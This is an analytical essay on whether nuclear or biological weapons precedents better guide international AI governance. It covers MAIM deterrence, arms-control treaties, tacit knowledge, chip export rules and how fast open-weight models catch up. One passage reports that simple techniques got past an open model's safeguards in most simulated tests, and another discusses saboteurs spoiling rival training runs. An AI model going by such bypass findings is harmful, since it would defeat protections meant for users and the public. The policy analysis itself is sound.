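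This kind of fear led the United States to seriously consider crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China could build a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would let a rival pursue superintelligence without trying to stop it, and they base their main proposal on that expectation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to seize a monopoly on advanced AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with espionage, and might then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack the data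 centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed.

MAD discouraged states from using weapons they already had by threatening a punishment they could not survive, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a state from completing an AI project by threatening to sabotage it. The closer nuclear precedent is therefore the sabotage of weapons programmes, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. The record of such efforts is not encouraging. The United States left China's programme alone, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme had not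 succeeded by November 2026, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but likewise doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. It also warns of escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable.

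Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping deterrence stable with measures borrowed from the Cold War. Governments would make clear which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities, as they once did with missile silos. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres. Burying a large one could in any case make construction take three to five times longer and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a project that runs chatbots from a bid for dominance. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only a verdict, so that no person learned the owner's secrets.

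The agreement against fortification is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Such an agreement may not last, because states do not readily stay vulnerable once they think they can protect themselves. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump announced a major expansion of missile defence, the "Golden Dome for America".

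Those who favor the biotechnology precedent can reply that AI is already in wide civilian use, whereas a decisive advantage from it is still only predicted. If AI benefits a state gradually, through thousands of products, a rival may have no single project to attack and no clear moment to attack. This is a good objection to MAIM, but a weaker defense of the BWC as a model for the United States and China. Most armies could do without biological weapons, so the ban on them is little evidence of whether rivals would give up something they badly wanted.

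### What the nuclear side takes from biology

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known adaptation of nuclear deterrence to AI, but it compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. It relies on deterrence between great powers and draws on the other precedents mainly for ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers and refuse requests for known pathogens, and the paper recommends that AI companies do something similar, with fuller access for researchers who can prove who they are and why they need it.

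The authors also invoke the BWC in proposing an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This looks inconsistent, because they dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development as ineffective without verification, and the BWC has no verification system. They put the BWC at the low end of a table that grades past proposals by how much control they involved. They prefer the middle, where they place the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

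A ban on release is easier to check than a ban on development, however, because anyone can test what a released model can do. A treaty without inspectors could work reasonably well for a ban on release, though it would be poor at detecting what a government was training in secret. It also would not stop a thief from passing stolen weights to a few buyers.

### Hatz's review

Hatz reviews 43 works that use the nuclear comparison and finds that much of its value does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. The works fall into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first plans for controlling it. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, and she places MAIM here. In a third group, researchers look for models for international institutions and agreements, very often the IAEA. The most recent group concerns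 domestic safety regulation and draws on how nuclear power stations are licensed, how accidents are reported and who pays for them.

She identifies three uses of nuclear history across these areas. One is to supply concepts, which can help even when the conclusions change. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

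Nuclear history also shows how attempts at international control can fail. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They see no comparable basis for an AI treaty until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

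Serious people in the 1940s discussed handing the most dangerous technology of their time to an international authority, which makes similar ideas for AI harder to dismiss as naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, propose an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI while setting rules for its use and sharing the benefits.

Hatz included only works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, so it is unsurprising that most of them found it useful. Her three uses are not unique to nuclear history, since the history of the BWC also contains concepts, warnings and a bold proposal that governments adopted. Her review is a good reason to keep studying nuclear weapons, but it does not show that they are the closer precedent. She also reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", the most popular nuclear model, stress its limitations.

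### Nuclear reasoning in 2026

Leading AI developers still reason from the nuclear case, but with reservations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to change policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his essay presents AI as a strategic weapon of states. But for domestic regulation, Amodei thinks the best comparisons at present are cars, aircraft and drugs. He would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold and let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. He thinks stricter measures might be necessary only if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which he believes could happen relatively soon.

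Amodei's position combines several precedents, and even his version of aviation safety uses compute to decide which models need testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued when he resigned that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. He was drawing on a different part of the nuclear record, and his call for careful operation under strict rules would make sense even if AI had no military value.

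The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a verified pause in AI development would require several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries eliminate a whole class of missiles, as evidence that such checks are possible. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build, and "We don't have that long."

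Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the old approach now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer. It sees more hope in agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces, where worry about AI has already led to modest steps that traditional arms control did not produce.

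## The case against relying on either precedent

Each precedent has critics who do not propose the other as a replacement. David Manheim argues in a short 2024 post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, that biological risk is a poor guide to AI. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue much the same about nuclear weapons in an AI Frontiers article. Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on what kind of AI developers build.

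### How biological risk differs from AI risk

Manheim first compares attack surfaces, the points at which something can do harm. A pathogen's attack surface is the host's body. Bodies change little and have evolved defences over a very long time, and medical researchers have studied them intensively. AI could do harm through bodies too, but also through computer systems, infrastructure, markets, courts and political institutions. Few of these are known to be robust, and nobody fully understands how they interact.

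Readers of the post objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunology is far from well understood. One reader wrote that an immunologist, if asked whether a new vaccine would trigger an autoimmune reaction, would tell the developer to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim replied that this is how medicine differs from AI, because medicine has an agreed, if expensive, way of finding out. He thinks AI has no way to verify that a system is safe without deploying it. That goes too far, since developers test models before release. But no AI test yet has the standing of a clinical trial, and people may still misuse a model that passes.

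The range of targets a technology can harm matters most for defence. Vaccines and disease surveillance protect people against many pathogens, but there is no similarly short list of protections against AI. The range of targets matters less for a treaty, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons before anyone uses them, and a limit on training AI models would not require anyone to predict which institution a model might damage.

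Manheim contrasted mitigation in public health, a mature field, with mitigation in AI, a new one. Public health has systems for responding to outbreaks, and decades of effort have made laboratory accidents rarer. He thought ways of reducing AI risk were almost entirely theoretical. He estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on them, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, against tens of trillions for global health. The sums are not comparable, because the health figure includes ordinary medical care while the AI figure covers only work on risk.

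He also counts the ban on biological weapons as a strength, saying that breaches in recent decades have been few, small and unsuccessful. This is true only if the count starts after the Soviet programme. Since nobody inspects BWC members, a lack of known breaches is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be under nuclear safeguards.

Manheim's last comparison concerns standards. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases, and they know where to send the reports. Rules for handling dangerous pathogens largely work when people follow them, although researchers often ignore the weaker rules for work whose dangers are speculative. In AI, Manheim wrote, it was unclear what anyone should report, no organization existed to receive reports, and nobody had to follow safety standards.

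Legislators have since filled some of these gaps. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes injury, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a portal run by the state's emergency office, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

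Manheim's complaint about the lack of standards holds up better today. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the state's bill sets no standards for what developers disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they choose the method. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) was still studying nine other industries to work out how the United States should design its incident reporting. There is still no treaty that bans dangerous AI as the BWC bans biological weapons.

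New laws do not address another of his points, that laboratory researchers accept safety rules partly because the rules protect them. A biologist who mishandles a culture may be the first to fall ill. An AI engineer who skips a safety test usually runs no more risk than a stranger does, and may benefit from an earlier release. Even an engineer who fears that AI could kill everyone gains little personal safety from being careful, because the rest of the world shares that danger.

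This weakens proposals for AI companies to copy the self-restraint of biologists, unless carelessness would harm the people responsible in some other way, such as through legal liability. It has less bearing on treaties, because fear of infection gives a scientist in a weapons programme a reason to work carefully but not to stop making weapons.

### A technology with many uses

Kahn and Horowitz wrote in response to people such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who was haunted by the bomb he helped to build, he recommended an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide. Kahn and Horowitz reply that AI is not a weapon. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI has uses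 throughout the economy, and Kahn and Horowitz expect even armed forces to use it largely for tasks such as supporting decisions.

They also argue that AI has no input that a group of countries can withhold from everyone else. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest to being such an input, but Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, states will also have less reason to stockpile the controlled chips.

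Kahn and Horowitz's most distinctive argument is that AI's strategic value depends on how well it performs, not on whether a country has it. With nuclear weapons, the first one makes the greatest difference, since even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. Aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity have no equivalent step, and Kahn and Horowitz put AI in the same group.

If AI becomes more useful gradually, an agreement to limit it has no natural threshold. Governments can ask whether a country has a bomb, but they would have to choose a limit on AI capability from a continuous scale. That makes negotiation harder but not impossible, since governments also choose limits for speed and pollution. Even with gradual progress overall, a particular dangerous ability might appear quite suddenly.

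Kahn and Horowitz allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might be an exception, giving its creator a lasting advantage and making possession matter as much as it does with nuclear weapons. But in June 2025, they called superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the possibility of such a breakthrough, so the two groups disagree largely about where AI is heading. The argument from continuous value becomes less reassuring as a breakthrough appears nearer.

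They also say that the risk of AI helping unskilled people to build weapons of mass destruction deserves attention, but that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. This comparison overlooks that thousands of people can download the same model in a day, whereas a doctorate takes years and produces one expert.

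Hatz finds the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology in several critiques of the nuclear precedent. This objection is weaker against the biological precedent, because a treaty built on the general purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention could ban particular uses of AI without treating all AI as a weapon.

A treaty that restricts the purposes of AI development would not help with a system that is dangerous whatever its owner intends. If developers built a model for medical research and lost control of it, they would not have broken any rule about purposes, because their purpose was peaceful throughout.

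Kahn and Horowitz's alternative, updating the institutions that already govern the places where people use AI, has a similar gap. A bank that uses AI to approve loans already answers to a bank regulator, but a company training a model with no particular use in mind may not answer to any of these institutions until somebody uses it.

### Different precedents for different kinds of AI

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these partly because influential people were already proposing to apply their rules to AI. The table below gives his scores on the characteristics he considers most relevant to governance.

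| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then considers three ways AI might develop. In one, AI is dangerous, dual-use and costly to build, and it depends on hardware that governments can monitor. It would then match nuclear technology on every row of the table, and something like an IAEA for AI might work. Vermeer adds that rivals would also have to agree on the danger, a condition that is not in the table. Writing in 2024, he found descriptions of AI catastrophe much less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war. He also thinks such an agency should assure countries that they can share the benefits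 of AI without building their own.

If AI turns out to pose little risk, Vermeer would use the internet as the precedent. The American government paid for much of the early research, then deliberately left technical standards to private organisations, which meant giving up some control. The main standards body once refused the government's request to change internet protocols to allow lawful interception of communications.

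In the remaining scenario, AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, and Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be the more useful model. Trusted bodies, such as national academies of science, would help researchers and companies agree on norms and write them into guidelines. Even this approach depends on agreement about the risk. Vermeer points out that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 letter failed at once, and that many people who signed the letter ignored the pause themselves.

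Vermeer's table does not quite support his choice of genetic engineering as the precedent for cheap, dangerous AI. If such AI ran on ordinary computers, it would match encryption on every row, because governments would have no physical asset to control. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and patients, which regulators can supervise. Vermeer prefers genetic engineering because its early rules worked and the controls on encryption did not, but those rules governed a technology that was easier to supervise than cheap AI would be.

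Vermeer wants to avoid repeating the history of encryption. For about two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strongest ones. Determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and American software companies appear to have lost sales to foreign competitors. Engineers also deliberately built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice in 2023. Vermeer expects that governments might have similar trouble restricting open-weight models, and he warns against policies that set national security against economic strength.

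The oddest entry in the table is the dual-use score for genetic engineering. Vermeer scores it "No" because he is describing biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference and deliberately excludes biological weapons. Allen and Chan, and Vaynman and Volpe, consider biology's potential military uses and treat it as highly dual-use.

Changing that entry to "Yes" simplifies the table. Nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering would then all be listed as risky and dual-use. They would differ only in how much it costs to compete and whether there is anything physical to control. For AI, both answers could change as training becomes cheaper.

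The change also shows how little we can learn from Asilomar about hostile states. The scientists there were trying to prevent accidents in their own laboratories. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, but the Soviet weapons programme continued.

### Judging a comparison by its purpose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Manheim that the differences between two things cannot be "compelling" in general. His example was that he and Manheim are extremely similar in how their hearts work but probably quite different in their taste in films. Asking whether the similarities outweigh the differences is meaningless unless someone has named a subject. On this view, a difference between AI and biology matters only when it undermines the point someone is using the comparison to make.

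*analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes arguments by analogy this way. If B leads to a conclusion C, and A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, then A leads to C too. For example, governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, so they should also regulate AI if it may do more harm than good. Which similarities are relevant depends on the conclusion.

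One of Byrnes's own examples is a good test. In it, someone argues that spreading knowledge is always good, so developers should release superintelligent AI for anyone to download. A critic asks whether it would be good to publish instructions that let anyone start a pandemic with widely available equipment. The first speaker answers that biological risks are nothing like AI, and cites Manheim's post.

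That answer fails because the critic is attacking the word "always", which a single harmful publication is enough to refute, however much AI and pathogens differ. The differences Manheim identifies would even help the critic, because a wider attack surface and weaker defences make it more dangerous to release a harmful AI system. But the critic has not shown that any particular model is as dangerous as the instructions. The comparison cannot show this without evidence about what the model enables people to do and how much skill they would still need.

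If the critic also argued that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, the differences Manheim describes would weaken that argument. Laboratory rules rely on established standards and on workers who have a personal reason to be careful, and AI has much less of either.

Manheim replied to Byrnes that careful people can distinguish such claims but that, in his experience, many do not. He offered to soften his title to say that biorisk is "often" an unhelpful analogy. He was also willing to say that AI is like biological weapons in that countries may pursue it for its apparent power without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. This specifies how the two are alike, as Byrnes wanted. Javorsky's headline, that AI should be treated like a biological weapon, leaves the likeness unspecified. Readers can check her narrower claim, that early rules can spare a young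 industry a public backlash, against the history of both fields.

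## How far knowledge and capability spread in each field

Published knowledge, tacit knowledge, equipment and finished products spread at very different speeds. Supporters of the biological precedent don't separate them when they say that AI and the life sciences are both too diffuse for any government to keep to itself. The two fields are most alike in published knowledge. In biology, tacit knowledge is the slowest to spread. In AI, the hardware for training a frontier model is the scarcest resource, but anyone can copy the finished model once its developer releases it.

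### Published knowledge

Most life-science research is published in journals that anyone with access to a university library can read. AI research used to be about as open, but the leading American companies now withhold much of theirs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and hardware out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, usually explain more of their methods. A newcomer can therefore learn from published work how to build a good model, though perhaps not the best one. Knowledge of frontier AI is, if anything, a little less widespread than knowledge of biology.

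### Why laboratory skill travels slowly

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins showed how much laboratories depended on tacit knowledge when they tried to copy a new kind of laser. None got one working from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, applied this idea to weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller efforts in Iraq, in South Africa and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and interviewed former weapons scientists. She found that access to materials and scientific literature was a poor predictor of success. Success depended more on whether specialists from different disciplines could work together for years, under managers who understood the science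 and political leaders who did not keep interfering.

Secret bioweapons programmes tend to divide their staff into compartments to prevent leaks, so one team cannot learn from another's mistakes. Iraq and South Africa both had state money and trained scientists, and both fell well short of their goals. Even the much larger Soviet programme took years to get an established process working at a new site, although it sent written instructions and experienced staff. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a ban slows down those who break it by forcing them to work in secret, even without inspections.

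The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group outside government using chemical and biological weapons. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. In the preceding years the cult had also tried several times to attack people with biological agents. As far as investigators could tell, those attempts killed nobody, even though the cult had plenty of money, its own buildings and members with science degrees.

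Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study. They describe a programme in which loyalty to the leader, Shoko Asahara, mattered more than competence. Asahara gave the biological work to a small trusted circle under a former graduate student, and the cult looked for specialists among its own believers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also treats the case as an organisational failure.

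Bad management cannot be the whole explanation for the biological programme's failure, because the cult's chemical programme had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, and it killed people. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to such groups than biological ones. Bad management hurt both programmes, but only the biological one, which depended more on skill, failed because of it.

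Critics think this research overstates how permanent the barrier is. Its cases are few and mostly old, and laboratories can now buy kits and services for steps that once needed a specialist. In the 2025 RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words, and that an AI model can then pass it on. One of their examples is the Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make the explosives for his 2011 attack. His case shows what a determined amateur can learn from text, although working with explosives is different from working with living things.

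*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a more direct test of the idea. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of standard laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with an AI model completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view for the models of mid-2025, but today's models are far more capable, so the barrier may now be lower.

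Skill spreads slowly in nuclear weapons design as well as in biology. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if designers stopped passing on their judgment, the world could partly forget how to make the bomb. The need for tacit knowledge has therefore helped to contain both older technologies, but it does less to contain AI, and this difference needs explaining.

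### Skill in AI

AI developers also rely on tacit knowledge to choose training data, keep thousands of chips working together for months and judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large suggest that some valuable knowledge is not in published papers.

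But only the people who train a model need this skill, because its results end up in the weights, which others can copy. When a skilled biologist leaves a laboratory, much of the skill leaves too, and the biologist can teach only a few people at a time. A biological sample can also spread, because microbes reproduce, but whoever receives it still has to know how to keep it alive and work with it safely.

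Developers can acquire some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they put a very large number of questions to a stronger model and train their own on its answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These showed that Chinese organisations were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models, partly to make up for their limited access to chips.

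Distillation, unlike a download, requires continued access to the stronger model, so the company that runs it can look for suspicious use and block it. Such defences are starting to work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that these defences are part of the reason the Chinese company Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Distillation also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps anyone take the lead, because the new model learns from the answers of an existing one.

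### Equipment and the cost of training

Hospitals, universities and factories around the world routinely use biological equipment. The chips for a frontier model are much scarcer and far more expensive. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if that rate continued.

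Companies rarely disclose the cost of a single training run, but their total spending on computing gives a rough guide. According to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The figure covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so no single run cost that much. Still, very few companies can raise money on the scale needed to compete at the frontier.

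It also has to obtain the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers have dealt with this shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Until recently, this meant they did not have to import any.

The United States restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the rule brings remote access to American chips into line with the controls on shipping them (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters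 or an ultimate parent in China. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence because officials fear that buyers there will divert them, though qualifying American companies are exempt.

Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the most capable open-weight model, expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

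These are insiders' forecasts about a rule that is barely two weeks old, and nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply it. But they are good evidence that hardware still constrains the leading Chinese laboratories. If knowledge and talent were enough, losing some rented chips would not delay Moonshot by six months. A comparable restriction on equipment would delay the world's leading biology laboratories less, because they could buy most of what they need elsewhere.

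Developers have ways around the constraint. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is a serious leak, but less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in one quarter.

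### How quickly open models catch up

The gap between closed and open-weight models measures how long scarce hardware keeps a new ability limited to a few developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

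When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, open models were only 64 days behind closed ones. That gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Even 64 days is a best case, because it is the delay for the highest level Kimi reached. Closed models had passed every lower level earlier, so the delay was longer for any lower-level ability that Kimi was the first open model to have.

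Dangerous abilities may spread more slowly than general ones. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put them four to seven months behind the frontier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

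The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

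Suppose a company releases a closed model on December 5, 2026 that can do something no public model could do before. The table shows when an open-weight model would gain the same ability under each measured lag.

| Measure | Lag | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: best open model, at its release | 64 days | February 7, 2027 |
| Raschka: best open model, on December 3 | 93 days | March 8, 2027 |
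| Epoch AI: general ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | April 2027 |
| AISI: hacking | 4–7 months | April to July 2027 |
| Raschka: best American open model, on December 3 | 177 days | May 31, 2027 |
| Barry: hacking | 6–7 months | June or July 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private tests | 8–10 months | August to October 2027 |

The dates run from early February to October, so the lag is uncertain by a factor of about five. Even the longest lag is short compared with the years it usually takes to negotiate an arms control treaty. The lag is also measured from the closed model's public release. A company that had already used the model internally for several months would have had a longer lead, as Raschka notes, and so would any government with access to it.

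Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run. The public download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent suitable machines, but a lone amateur would find it harder. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. By that measure, the new ability would reach home computers by about December 2027.

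*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 on the day of release would cost about $77 a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would leave the price at $100 to $200. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium, and more slowly after that.

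These figures exclude the cost of training a model. But once a developer has paid for training and released the model, everyone else needs to pay only for using it, and that price is falling.

### A case from 2026

One dangerous AI capability has already spread beyond its first developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Because the company expected other models to catch up, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that Z.ai's open model had strong capabilities of the same kind.

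In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in presenting open models as unsafe. But their account of the model's abilities matches Barry's, which also ranks it first among open models for hacking.

The restriction delayed the spread of the ability by about five months, and the defenders used that time well. Supporters of compute controls hope for this kind of delay, but nuclear safeguards have been much more successful, keeping fissile material out of most countries' hands for decades.

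### What could change the pace

The spread of powerful AI currently depends on decisions by a few companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon can afford to train models near the frontier and have chosen to publish the weights. If they stopped, everyone else would have to rely on older models, at least until another developer with enough chips took their place. A government that wanted to slow the spread of biological skill would have no such small group to persuade.

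The chip rule could have some of the same effect. If Moonshot's releases came twelve months apart instead of six, and no other developer filled the gap, the table's date of March 8 could slip to September 2027. Closed laboratories may also pull ahead by training their models continually on feedback from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that open developers would struggle to match this advantage, and that the long-term contest is mainly economic because developers need revenue from AI to pay for the next round of investment.

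Other changes would speed up diffusion. China could make better chips, or developers could find model designs that need fewer chips, as Z.ai says it has. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and publish them, which would eliminate the lag immediately.

Developers of open models can also hold back a particular ability while releasing the rest. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working cyberattacks before publishing the model's weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If others can't restore such skills by retraining the model, general ability could spread in months while the most dangerous skills take longer. However, this was a voluntary measure by one company, and GLM-5.3 was already available without a similar reduction.

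How quickly biological capability spreads depends mostly on whether machines can take over the skilled work. An AI model that could guide a beginner through each failed experiment, or an automated laboratory that ran experiments to order, would turn tacit knowledge into something people could download or buy. Biological capability would then spread much more like AI capability does now, and governments could no longer count on the difficulty of the work to protect them.

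## The secret Soviet programme

When the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to break it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to the end of 1971. The Communist Party's Central Committee then approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that had begun in 1928.

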